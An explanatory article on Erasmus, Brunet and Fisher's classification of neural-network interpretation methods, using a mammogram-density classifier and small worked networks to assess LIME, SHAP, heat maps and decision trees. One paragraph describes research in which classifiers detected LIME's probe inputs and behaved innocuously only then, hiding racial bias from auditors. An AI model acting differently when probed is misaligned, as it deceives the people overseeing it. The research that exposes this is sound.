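# Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's classification of interpretation methods for neural networks

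## What is being interpreted: explanations of a neural network

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that tries to make neural networks understandable to the people who build and use them. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into outputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. Neural networks can be very accurate but very hard to follow. Researchers have many techniques for making them easier to follow, such as heatmaps of the pixels that most affected an output, or decision trees that imitate a network, but they use "interpretability" to mean several different things.

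*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) defines interpretability and uses the definition to classify interpretation techniques. An interpretation is total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic. The paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology*, online in November 2020 and in print in 2021. Its authors worked at the University of Johannesburg, Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science and the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute, and most of their examples come from medicine.

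Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher address an argument about accuracy and trust. Hard diagnostic tasks seem to need complex networks, which many people assume are less explainable. If nobody can explain a system's recommendations, nobody can assess whether it deserves trust. The argument implies that the more accurate a medical system is, the harder it is to tell whether to rely on it. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

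Some researchers respond to the complexity of neural networks by preferring simpler models, even if they are less accurate. Others look for ways to make complex networks more explainable. A third group sees no special problem, either because human decision-makers raise the same difficulty or because a simple model sometimes performs equally well. Erasmus and colleagues dispute the assumption that complexity makes a network less explainable. They argue that neural networks of any size satisfy several accounts of explanation that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s, because adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable (the "indefeasibility thesis"). They argue that complexity instead makes the explanation harder for people to understand.

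### How the network computes, and the breast-density example

When the input is an image, the network receives the brightness values of its pixels. Each node in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. The output layer produces one number for each possible class, and the program assigns the image to the class with the highest number. During training, an algorithm compares the outputs with known answers for thousands of examples and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers.

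The paper's main example is a network that rates breast density from mammograms. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which shows up white on the image. Density raises the risk of breast cancer, and the white tissue can hide a tumour. Radiologists grade density by eye as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense, the four categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Grading by eye is still the clinical standard, according to Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density*.

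In *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), Lehman, Yala and colleagues at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built the classifier on ResNet-18, a standard design for image recognition. Its 18 layers are 17 convolutional layers, each of which slides small grids of weights across the image, and a final layer that connects every remaining value to every output. They trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, treating the density recorded by the original radiologist as the right answer, and tested it on mammograms held back from training. Erasmus and colleagues put the number of test images at 8,977, but the study's abstract and Yee's trade report, *AI effective for assessing breast density*, both give 8,677. The higher figure looks like a copying error.

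The team compared the classifier with radiologists in three settings. MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer* gives the percentages. The kappa scores measure agreement across the four classes, corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Setting | Mammograms | Whose ratings | Four classes | Dense or not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
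| Held-out test | 8,677 | The original radiologists, 2009–2011 | 77% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Reader study | 500 | Five radiologists in consensus, blind to the model | not given | not given | 0.78 |
| Clinical use | 10,763 | Eight radiologists who saw the model's rating | 90% | 94% | 0.85 |

"Dense or not" merges the two upper categories and the two lower ones.

The 94% in the bottom row is the rate at which the clinic's radiologists accepted the model's ratings (10,149 of 10,763). According to MIT News, a separate machine intercepted each scan and attached a rating, which the radiologist who opened the scan then accepted or rejected. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion in a borderline case, so the figure does not show that the classifier did better in practice than in the laboratory. The blind reader study provides cleaner evidence, and its kappa falls between the other two.

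Later evidence suggests that the model shifts radiologists' ratings. Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*, compared 85,124 screening mammograms from 2017 and 2019 at three sites, two of which had adopted the model in between. The odds of a "dense" rating fell by 7% and 19% at those two sites and rose by 13% at the third. Dontchos and colleagues regard the drop as a gain in accuracy, which it may be. It also means that when radiologists who use the model agree with it, their ratings are not independent of its output.

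These figures record how often a program and a radiologist chose the same density category, and do not concern cancer. Radiologists often disagree with one another. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* cites a study of 30 radiology facilities in which individual readers rated from 6.3% to 84.5% of mammograms as dense. Gastounioti, Desai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* that the true density of a breast could be measured only by removing it, so radiologists' ratings usually have to serve as the truth. In the Radiological Society of North America's report *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, Lehman said that when the radiologist and the model disagreed, the model was not necessarily wrong.

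### Explaining one classification

In the accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues use, every explanation has three parts. The *explanandum* is what is being explained, such as the classification of one mammogram as dense. The *explanans* is the set of statements that explain it. The *process of explanation* links the two, and the accounts differ mainly in which links they allow.

On the deductive-nomological account, the link between an explanation and what it explains is a deduction. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the account in 1948, and the modern debate largely grew from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. The argument must be sound, and its conclusion must depend on at least one premise that is a law of nature or a law-like statement. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball will roll across a flat table from the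 law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close to the ball.

The same form fits the classifier. To explain why it classed a particular mammogram as dense, one would write down:

1. the network's architecture and all its weights, which together fix the output for any image;
2. the rule that the program assigns an image to its most probable class;
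3. the pixel values of this mammogram.

The classification follows from these premises by arithmetic. For example, suppose a toy network receives an "image" of two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.4, and has two nodes that replace negative sums with zero. Node A has weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4. Node B has weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −0.9 + 0.4 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The score for "dense" is A's value, 1.4, and the score for "not dense" is half of A's value plus twice B's, or 0.7. The network chooses the class with the higher score, so it classifies the image as dense. This derivation is a complete deductive-nomological explanation of the output. The explanation for a real mammogram has the same form, but with 18 layers, millions of weights and a full-size image.

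Erasmus and colleagues also list the output value among the premises. It is better left out, because the output is what the deduction is supposed to reach, and an argument that assumes its conclusion explains nothing. Although a table of weights describes only a single program, it is general in the way a law is. The weights determine the output for every image anyone could feed in, so they also determine what the rating would have been if some patch of the mammogram had been darker. That seems enough for an account that requires only law-like premises.

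### Three other accounts

Hempel's *inductive-statistical* account covers cases in which the premises make the explanandum probable without guaranteeing it, as when a mutated *BRCA1* gene explains a patient's breast cancer. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the classifier's success rate. The премises are the training procedure and the mammograms used in training, and the probable result is high agreement with experts. These premises can explain the 87% in the held-out test, but explaining the 94% in the clinic would also require the premise that the radiologists could see the model's rating.

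Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account explains an event by citing the causal processes that led to it, such as a sound wave moving through air, and the interactions in which those processes alter one another. Erasmus and colleagues treat feeding the mammogram into the classifier and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between nodes and layers as interactions.

*New-mechanist* accounts explain by describing a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The classifier's entities are its nodes and layers, its activities are signalling, input and output, and the mechanism runs from the input image to the final classification. The description could also include the electrical circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues stop at the nodes and layers unless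 something suggests that the ratings depend on the hardware.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher call all four of these explanation-sketches, and nobody has written any of them out in full for a real mammogram. They claim that the material for doing so exists. This is hard to dispute for the deductive version, since anyone with a copy of the program has every weight and can rerun every step.

### Why an explanation may not help

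The deductive explanation would be useless to a radiologist, because it contains millions of numbers and no mention of tissue. Some philosophers would conclude that it is not an explanation at all. On *pragmatic* accounts, explaining is something one does for an audience, and an explanation fails if its audience still does not understand.

Erasmus and colleagues reply by separating explanation from understanding. They draw on recent philosophical work which holds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation of it and also something more, which does not depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Michael Strevens says it is grasping a correct explanation, which is a psychological state. Henk de Regt says the explanation must rest on an intelligible theory, and a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it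 without doing the exact calculation. The table of weights fails de Regt's test badly, because nobody can look at it and say how a whiter patch in one corner of the mammogram would change the rating, although a computer can calculate the answer at once.

Even if understanding something requires an explanation of it, a person can have the explanation and still not understand. A student can copy out a valid proof, for example, without seeing why the theorem holds. On this view, people who conclude that a large network "cannot be explained" because nobody can follow it are making an invalid inference.

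People also differ in what they need to understand an explanation. One that satisfies the engineer who built the classifier may mean nothing to the radiologist who uses it, and the patient is even less likely to understand it. Complexity makes an explanation harder to hold in mind, and people vary in how much they can hold, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

How much is achieved by separating explanation from understanding depends partly on what one means by "explain". Doctors who demand an explainable system want something they can use, not proof that a list of weights exists, and Erasmus and colleagues accept that many explanations, by their standard, are bad ones. Andrés Páez, whose work they discuss, rejects the premise that understanding needs an explanation. He holds that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can understand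 such systems by other means. The separation is still useful to someone who accepts neither side's vocabulary, because it replaces a vague complaint about black boxes with the narrower task of turning a correct account of what the network did into a version that a particular person can follow.

### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". It starts with an explanation that its user finds hard to understand (the *interpretandum*) and produces another (the *interpretans*). The process of interpretation shows how the new explanation relates to the old one. Interpretability is the ability to provide an interpretation.

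This definition differs from ordinary usage in machine learning, where people speak of interpreting a network, a model or a dataset. Erasmus and colleagues treat "interpreting a network" as shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves the network. They also reject the use of "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. An explanation that nobody can follow can still be interpretable if someone has a way to turn it into one that people can follow.

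The radiologist in the earlier example has an explanation made up of three premises containing millions of numbers. An engineer might instead offer a short statement that the white area in the upper part of the image pushed the score towards "dense". This second explanation of the same rating is far easier to understand. To count as an interpretation of the first, it must come with an account of how the engineer got from the weights and pixel values to the white area. Without that account, the radiologist has only a plausible remark about a mammogram, which might describe the tissue correctly but be wrong about how the network produced its rating.

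## How to classify an interpretation

Suppose an engineer turns an explanation that uses a table of weights into one that refers to white tissue. To classify this interpretation, the engineer writes out the explanans, process and explanandum of each explanation, then asks three questions about the pair.

| Question | Answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts changed? | Total or partial | Total if explanans, process and explanandum all differ; partial if only some do |
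| How much does the new explanation cover? | Global or local | Global if it keeps the full range of outputs; local if its explanandum is a subset of the old one |
| How does the new model relate to the network? | Approximative or isomorphic | Approximative if its outputs are close to the network's; isomorphic if it is equivalent but in a more familiar form |

The three questions are easier to follow on a very small network than on a mammogram classifier. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. They use this example only to illustrate local interpretation, but it can illustrate all three questions with some arithmetic that is not in their paper.

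This network needs only two nodes. Node A multiplies the input by 1 and node B multiplies it by −1. Both replace a negative result with zero, and the output layer adds the two values. For the input −0.6, A gives 0 and B gives 0.6, so the output is 0.6. In the starting explanation, the weights and the input are the explanans, the arithmetic is the process, and the output is the explanandum.

### Which parts changed

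In a total interpretation, all three parts of the new explanation differ from those of the old one. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of an explanation that mentions an unfamiliar variable, *v*, in every part. Its explanandum is that *v* is relevant to classifying breast tissue. Someone looks into how the system was set up, finds that *v* stands for "radiologically white tissue", and replaces *v* with that phrase throughout. Every part now reads differently, so even this very small change is a total interpretation.

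A partial interpretation changes only some of the parts. Erasmus and colleagues mostly have in mind cases where the explanandum stays the same, because someone who asks why the network classed a mammogram as dense usually still wants that question answered. One method is to find a new explanans and show how it arises from the old one. Another is to keep the premises and the conclusion and find a shorter deduction between them. They cite Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem, according to which any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, as an example of a deduction too long to hold in mind.

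The small network allows both kinds. Replacing the weights with the statement "the network drops the sign" gives a new explanans for the same output. Someone who keeps the weights but notices that A and B are never both above zero can skip half of the arithmetic, which changes only the process.

Whether an interpretation is total or partial can depend on whether explananda are sentences or facts, a difficulty that Erasmus and colleagues do not discuss. If *v* is the same thing as white tissue, then "*v* is relevant" and "white tissue is relevant" are different sentences that report the same fact. Replacing one with the other is therefore total if explananda are sentences and partial if they are facts. Erasmus and colleagues allow both, but their own example works only for sentences, so it seems best to compare sentences.

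The label "partial" also omits what kind of information replaced the old explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes a typology that records this by labeling which part of machine learning each explanation uses and which part it explains. The parts include the dataset, the training procedure, the model with its parameters, and the function that the model computes. In this typology, "the network drops the sign" moves the explanans from the model's parameters to its function. An engineer looking for a faulty node would lose useful information in that move, but a user who only wants to predict the output would not.

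### How much the new explanation covers

Erasmus and colleagues call an explanation E′ local relative to another explanation, E, if and only if its explanandum, D′, is a subset of E's explanandum, D. This definition applies whether the explanations cite laws, causes or mechanisms.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher first use Newton's law of gravitation as an illustration. Together with the planets' masses and distances, the law explains the force between each of the 28 pairs formed by the eight planets. A narrower law that covers only the Earth's attraction explains the seven pairs that include the Earth, so its explanation is local relative to that of the general law. The general law implies the narrower one, but not the other way round.

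For the absolute-value network, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher restrict the inputs to positive numbers. The function h(x) = |x| then becomes f(x) = x, which is simpler because signs no longer matter. The outputs for positive inputs are a subset of all the outputs, so the new explanation is local.

The paper makes a slip in writing this out, because the local explanation still lists −1 among its inputs. For −1, f(x) = x gives −1, but the network outputs 1. The restriction has to apply to the inputs as well as to the function. Any local explanation needs the same restriction, because a user who does not know which inputs it covers may apply it to a case where it is false.

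In the extreme case, which Erasmus and colleagues call "somewhat trivializing", a local interpretation explains a single classification. The explanation can be just a list of the features that most affected the output, such as particular pixels, and it indicates which changes to the input would alter the result.

A global interpretation keeps the whole range, but there are two views of what that range is. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez takes the target of a global method to be the function the model computes. He objects that the four accounts of explanation in *What is Interpretability?* explain individual facts and so leave out global interpretation. In the absolute-value example, however, the explanandum is a set of particular outputs, each of which can be deduced separately. On that reading, the four accounts can handle global interpretation. They would still not explain why training produced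 this function rather than another, which may be what someone asking about a whole model wants to know.

### How the new model relates to the network

If an interpretation changes the explanandum, it is not obvious why understanding the new explanation should help anyone understand the original phenomenon. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the two explanations must be suitably related, and they propose approximation and isomorphism as suitable relationships.

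To approximate a network f(x), one finds a more understandable function g(x) with similar outputs. As an example, the paper measures similarity by the squared deviation, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx, over the range of inputs. The integral adds up the squared differences, and squaring keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out.

Suppose the simpler function has to be a straight line and the inputs run from −1 to 1. The absolute value falls to the left of 0 exactly as it rises to the right, so the best line is flat and gives the average output, 1/2, for every input. Between 0 and 1 the squared error is ∫(x − 1/2)² dx = 1/12, and the left half has the same error, for a total of 1/6.

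Fitting the line to a smaller range does not necessarily help. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the best line is the constant 0.05, and the squared error is about 0.00017, a thousand times smaller than before. But the line is still flat. Anyone who reads its slope as the influence of the input will conclude that the input does not matter near zero, when any move away from zero raises the output by the distance moved. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the best line is g(x) = x, which is exactly right. A small error therefore does not show that a local approximation has the influences right.

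A decision tree is more flexible than a line. It applies yes-or-no tests to the input and gives a fixed output at each end point, or leaf. Suppose a tree divides the range from −1 to 1 into n equal pieces, where n is even, and gives the average output on each. A piece of width w contributes w³/12 to the squared error. Each of the n pieces has width 2/n, so the total is n × (2/n)³/12 = 2/(3n²).

| Replacement for the network | Squared error on [−1, 1] |
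|---|---|
| Best straight line (the constant 1/2) | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Tree with 2 leaves | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | 1/24 ≈ 0.042 |
| Tree with 10 leaves | 1/150 ≈ 0.0067 |
| Tree with 100 leaves | 1/15,000 ≈ 0.00007 |
| "If x is negative, output −x; otherwise output x" | 0 |

Two leaves are no better than the flat line, because the average output is 1/2 on both sides of zero. Beyond that, using ten times as many leaves cuts the squared error a hundredfold but makes the tree longer to read. Erasmus and colleagues describe the same trade-off for real networks. As a replacement model becomes more accurate, we lose whatever understanding came from simplification, and its only remaining advantage is being a different sort of model.

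The rule in the last row is an isomorphic interpretation, which is an equivalent model in a more familiar form. The rule also matches the network part by part, since node B is active when the input is negative and node A when it is positive. It is shorter than the four-leaf tree and has no error, because its branches contain formulas instead of fixed numbers. The length a replacement model needs to reach a given accuracy depends on what it is allowed to contain.

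Exact rules of this kind exist for much larger networks. In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the fact that when a network's nodes replace negative sums with zero, its output follows a linear formula for any given pattern of active and inactive nodes. However, the number of possible patterns grows rapidly, from four with two nodes to as many as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with 100 nodes. A complete list of rules could therefore be perfectly accurate but too long to be useful to a reader.

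A completely faithful explanation of a model can still be helpful. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. The absolute-value rule is completely faithful, and Rudin is right that anyone who had the rule would not need the network. But the rule is also much easier to read than the weights. When a completely faithful explanation of a large network doesn't help, the reason is usually its length.

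### What counts as equivalent

Erasmus and colleagues explain isomorphism mostly by example, and do not settle what the two models must have in common. One possible requirement is that they have the same outputs. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) uses a looser standard. Its method looks for a human-readable function among all those that contain the same information as one of the network's output neurons. By that standard x² could replace |x|, since the square root of x² is |x|. It would rank any two inputs in the same order as |x|, but its squared error between −1 and 1 is 1/15, worse than the four-leaf tree's.

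*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It treats a model's input-output function as a sufficient description of what the model does, but holds that interpretability requires understanding the underlying computation. By that standard, a table listing the absolute value of every input would be a poor interpretation of the two-node network, even though its outputs would all be correct. Anyone who calls an interpretation isomorphic should therefore say whether it preserves the outputs, the information in them or the steps that lead to them.

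### Where the distinctions overlap

Erasmus and colleagues divide total interpretation into approximation and isomorphism, each of which can be local or global. They don't subdivide partial interpretation in this way, so the three pairs of terms don't produce eight combinations. In *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), a later reply to a critic, Erasmus and Brunet list "local, partial, and approximative interpretation" together, which seems to treat the terms more as separate labels.

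The small network example suggests that the later usage is better. For the input −0.6, the exact rule and the network both give 0.6. The rule explains the same output from different premises, so it is isomorphic and partial. The four-leaf tree gives 0.75, so a deduction from it reaches a different conclusion, which makes the interpretation total as well as approximative.

This changes if the explanandum is a label. Suppose a program calls an input "large" when the network's output is above 1/2. The tree gives 0.75 for inputs further than 1/2 from zero and 0.25 for the rest, so it assigns every input the same label as the network. The tree then explains the same explanandum in a different way, and is approximative and partial. The breast-density classifier reports a category, so a replacement model could get the probabilities slightly wrong and still explain the rating the radiologist sees.

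Local and partial interpretation also conflict under one of the paper's descriptions. Erasmus and colleagues write that a partial interpretation is "just a re-explanation of the same explanandum". A strictly local interpretation has a smaller explanandum than the original, so it cannot be partial in this sense. It may not be total either, because someone could keep all the weights and inputs as the explanans and derive only one of the outputs, leaving the explanans unchanged. This case counts as partial if "partial" is defined as changing some parts of the explanation but not all of them.

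The definition of "local" has a different problem. Every set is a subset of itself, so every explanation is local relative to itself, and a global interpretation that keeps the explanandum unchanged is local too. In their review of the field, *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) say that a local interpretation explains only "a proper part" of the original phenomenon. This definition removes the overlap and is probably what Erasmus and colleagues meant.

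Some pairs still fit neither type. Sentences about white tissue are not a subset of sentences about *v*, although they may cover the same images. The tree's output of 0.75 is not among the network's outputs for −0.6, so a local approximation can fail the subset test merely because its outputs differ from the network's. Comparing the sets of inputs that the two explanations cover would solve both problems. An interpretation that goes from one image to all images would still fit neither type, because it covers more than the explanation it started from.

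### From close to identical

Erasmus and colleagues also blur the line between approximation and isomorphism. Neural networks and trees can both approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. When a tree approximates a network to an arbitrary degree, they write, "we have, in a way, gone beyond approximation into interpretation by isomorphism". The qualifier "in a way" is needed because the error 2/(3n²) can be made as small as one likes but is above zero for every n. No finite tree with fixed outputs at its leaves is equivalent to |x|, though the two-branch rule is.

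The step is easier to defend for labels. Dong and colleagues distinguish a model whose outputs are always within some error δ of the network's from one that always gives the same label as the network, and they argue that a small enough δ guarantees the same labels. This is true for any single input where one class scores strictly highest. But if inputs vary continuously, no single δ works for all of them, because some lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. For example, adding 0.001 to every output of the absolute-value network changes the label of the input 0.4995 to "large". Digital images are finite in number, so some δ would work for a real classifier without ties, although it might be extremely small.

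The squared deviation gives a weaker guarantee, since it is a total over many inputs. A model that matches |x| everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it is wrong by 1, has a squared error of 0.0001. A tree with 82 equal pieces has almost the same squared error, but is never wrong by more than about 0.012. If the inputs were patients, the first model would give a few of them a completely wrong explanation, and its squared error would not reveal this.

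### Equivalent models can differ in how well people understand them

Erasmus and colleagues say that understanding is "not isomorphism invariant", meaning that someone who understands one model may not understand another that is isomorphic to it. They compare this to understanding a sentence in English but not its equivalent in a language one does not know. This is also why isomorphic interpretation can work, since a person who cannot follow one model may be able to follow an isomorphic one.

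The absolute-value function can be written in several equivalent ways, including the two-branch rule, √(x²), the larger of x and −x, and the weights of two nodes. A child could use the rule, but the square root requires some algebra and the convention that roots are never negative. The forms also differ on de Regt's test, which is whether someone can see roughly what follows without calculating. The rule, unlike the weights, makes it fairly obvious that the output rises in both directions from zero.

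*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) reaches a similar point from a formal definition: a model is interpretable for a user if, under some translation, its inferences always agree with the user's. The paper notes that users may still find some interpretable functions hard to understand. It also notes that checking the agreement case by case is impractical, because even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

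Given a proof that a neural network is equivalent to a familiar model, an engineer can apply conclusions about the familiar model to the network. But finding out whether a radiologist would draw the right conclusions from the familiar model requires testing radiologists.

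## Where existing techniques fall

Most techniques for image classifiers are local because they address a narrow question, such as why the network gave a particular mammogram its rating. A few describe the whole network. The two-pixel network from the breast-density example is small enough to show what each technique produces. For pixels x₁ and x₂, node A computes 2x₁ − x₂ and node B computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. The score for "dense" is A, which is 1.4 for the image (0.9, 0.4), and the score for "not dense" is A/2 + 2B.

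### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need the network's weights. To explain one rating, it makes many altered copies of the image with some patches blanked out, runs the network on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. It then fits a linear model g that uses only a few patches, by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

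Here f(z) is the network's score for copy z, π(z) is the copy's closeness weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of patches in g. The first term favors accuracy near the original image, and the second favors using fewer patches. Erasmus and colleagues class the method as local, because it explains one output, and as approximative, because g only has to roughly match the network.

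LIME's result depends on how it weights the copies. In the two-pixel network, blanking means setting a pixel to 0. The original scores 1.4, pixel 1 alone scores 1.8, and pixel 2 alone and the all-black copy both score 0. If all four count equally, the best linear model has coefficients of +1.6 for pixel 1 and −0.2 for pixel 2. If the all-black copy has almost no weight, the coefficients become +1.4 and −0.4. The second pixel's apparent influence doubles, even though the network and image are unchanged. Páez notes that LIME's results can also differ when someone repeats the sampling, and that they do not carry over to similar images.

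The altered copies may also look nothing like real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that judged real defendants by race but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever an input looked like one of LIME's altered copies. LIME then produced innocuous explanations for a racist classifier. LIME's linear model could fit the altered copies well and still be wrong about every real defendant, so a low error means little unless one knows which inputs it was measured on.

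Honest networks have a milder form of the problem, in that their probabilities can be unreliable on altered inputs. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes a method called ReCalX that corrects these probabilities before computing the explanation.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference input, switches features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. A feature's contribution is its average change over all possible orders. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

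φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their actual values. Practical versions estimate this sum, because the number of sets doubles with each feature.

The two-pixel network has only two orders, so the contributions are easy to compute exactly. They depend heavily on the reference:

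| Reference image | Its score for "dense" | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Each row is correct and adds up to the difference between 1.4 and the reference score, but each uses a different reference. Pixel 1 is the main reason the image scores higher than a black one, but it slightly lowers the score relative to a white one. A SHAP plot that does not state its reference is therefore incomplete. Users usually average over a sample of background inputs, which makes the choice of reference harder to see.

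Erasmus and colleagues group SHAP with LIME as methods that measure distance between inputs and approximate the network near one of them. This describes LIME better than SHAP, whose contributions add up exactly to the explained score, leaving no approximation error for that output. The error appears on the partly blanked images. With the black reference, the contributions imply a score of 1.6 for pixel 1 alone, while the network gives 1.8. If the explanandum is a single number, any set of contributions with the right total matches it, so the distinction between approximative and isomorphic means almost nothing. It becomes useful only when one compares the network with SHAP's additive model over several inputs.

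### Pixel heat maps

Erasmus and colleagues place heat maps among local and approximative interpretations. The simplest heat map colours each pixel by the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. For the image (0.9, 0.4), the gradient of the "dense" score is 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second.

For this kind of network, the gradient is exact over a limited range: the score equals 2x₁ − x₂ as long as node A is active. Outside that range, the gradient can be badly misleading. For the image (0.1, 0.4), node A is inactive, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank. Yet raising the first pixel to 0.9 would raise the score from 0 to 1.4.

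Some heat maps have a worse defect, which is that they depend very little on what the network's later layers have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular variant, guided backpropagation, stayed almost the same when the later layers were random, and resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

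Such a map shows the mammogram's edges and is not even a poor approximation of the original explanation. An interpretation has to show how the new explanation relates to the original, but most of the original's premises could be replaced with noise without changing the map.

Erasmus and colleagues also describe feature-detector visualisation as local and approximative. This technique produces an image that activates one hidden node as strongly as possible. The label "local" fits badly, because what a hidden node responds to is not a subset of the network's outputs.

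### Trees that imitate the network

Distillation trains a second model to imitate the original network. An engineer generates inputs, runs the network on them and trains a decision tree on the resulting input-output pairs. The tree covers the network's whole range of inputs but only has to approximate its outputs, so Erasmus and colleagues class it as global and approximative. They note that linear models are usually too inflexible for this job.

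The standard early example is *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) by Frosst and Hinton. A "soft" tree sends each input down both branches with different probabilities. Their neural network classified 99.21% of test images of handwritten digits correctly. A soft tree with eight levels of questions reached 94.45% when trained on the data alone, and 96.76% when also trained on the network's outputs.

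These percentages measure how often each model identifies the correct digit. The tree's quality as an interpretation depends on how often it agrees with the network, and the percentages only put limits on that. On the 10,000 test images, the tree made 324 errors and the network made 79. They disagreed on at least 245 images, if the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, and on at most 403, if the two never misclassified the same image.

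Erasmus and colleagues cite this work for the point that distilling useful networks tends to produce very large trees. Even a tree with eight levels contains 255 questions, each a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, for a total of about 200,000 weights. Following a single image to its most likely leaf still requires reading eight of these sums.

Páez raises a further objection to substitute models of this kind. The accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues use require true premises, and a tree that only approximates the network is a false description of it. Including the error in the premises fixes this. The four-leaf tree for |x| gives 0.75 for the input −0.6 and is never wrong by more than 0.25, so the network's output lies between 0.5 and 1. Every premise is now true, though the conclusion is less precise. However, this requires a guaranteed limit on the error, which distillation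 from sampled inputs does not provide.

### Trees that equal the network

An exact tree avoids the problem. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network whose nodes replace negative sums with zero has a tree that holds the exact rules described earlier. Each path records a pattern of active nodes, and each leaf holds that pattern's linear formula. The tree is the clearest isomorphic interpretation among existing techniques, and it is also global.

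For example, the tree for the two-pixel network first tests whether 2x₁ is greater than x₂, which determines whether node A is active. It then tests whether x₂ is greater than x₁, which determines whether node B is active.

| Node A | Node B | Score for "dense" | Score for "not dense" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 2x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂/2 |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.5x₂ − x₁ |
| Inactive | Active | 0 | 2x₂ − 2x₁ |

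Only a completely black image leaves both nodes inactive. A user who needs only the label, not the scores, can simplify further by comparing the two scores in each row. The network outputs "dense" exactly when x₁ is greater than five-sixths of x₂, so this one test can replace the whole network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) automates this kind of conversion for networks that choose the option with the highest score.

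The gradient heat map for (0.9, 0.4) is the formula in one leaf of this tree, 2x₁ − x₂, without the path that specifies when the formula applies. Adding the path would make the map an exact local interpretation, but for a real mammogram the path would have to include the state of every node.

The full tree is usually far too large to write down, because the possible number of patterns doubles with each node. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) cites this upper limit on the number of leaves. It also cites a formula for a number that well-arranged networks can reach, which multiplies from layer to layer. For a network with two inputs and three layers of eight nodes, the two formulas give about 16.8 million and a little over 9,000. If all 24 nodes sat in one layer, the maximum would be 301, so the large number of leaves comes mostly from depth.

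The tree grows because it has to represent each combination of nodes separately, whereas a network reuses the same nodes in many combinations. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used this property to design networks that behave like trees. M nodes can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 nodes can represent about a million leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* describes finding and storing all the pieces as an open challenge.

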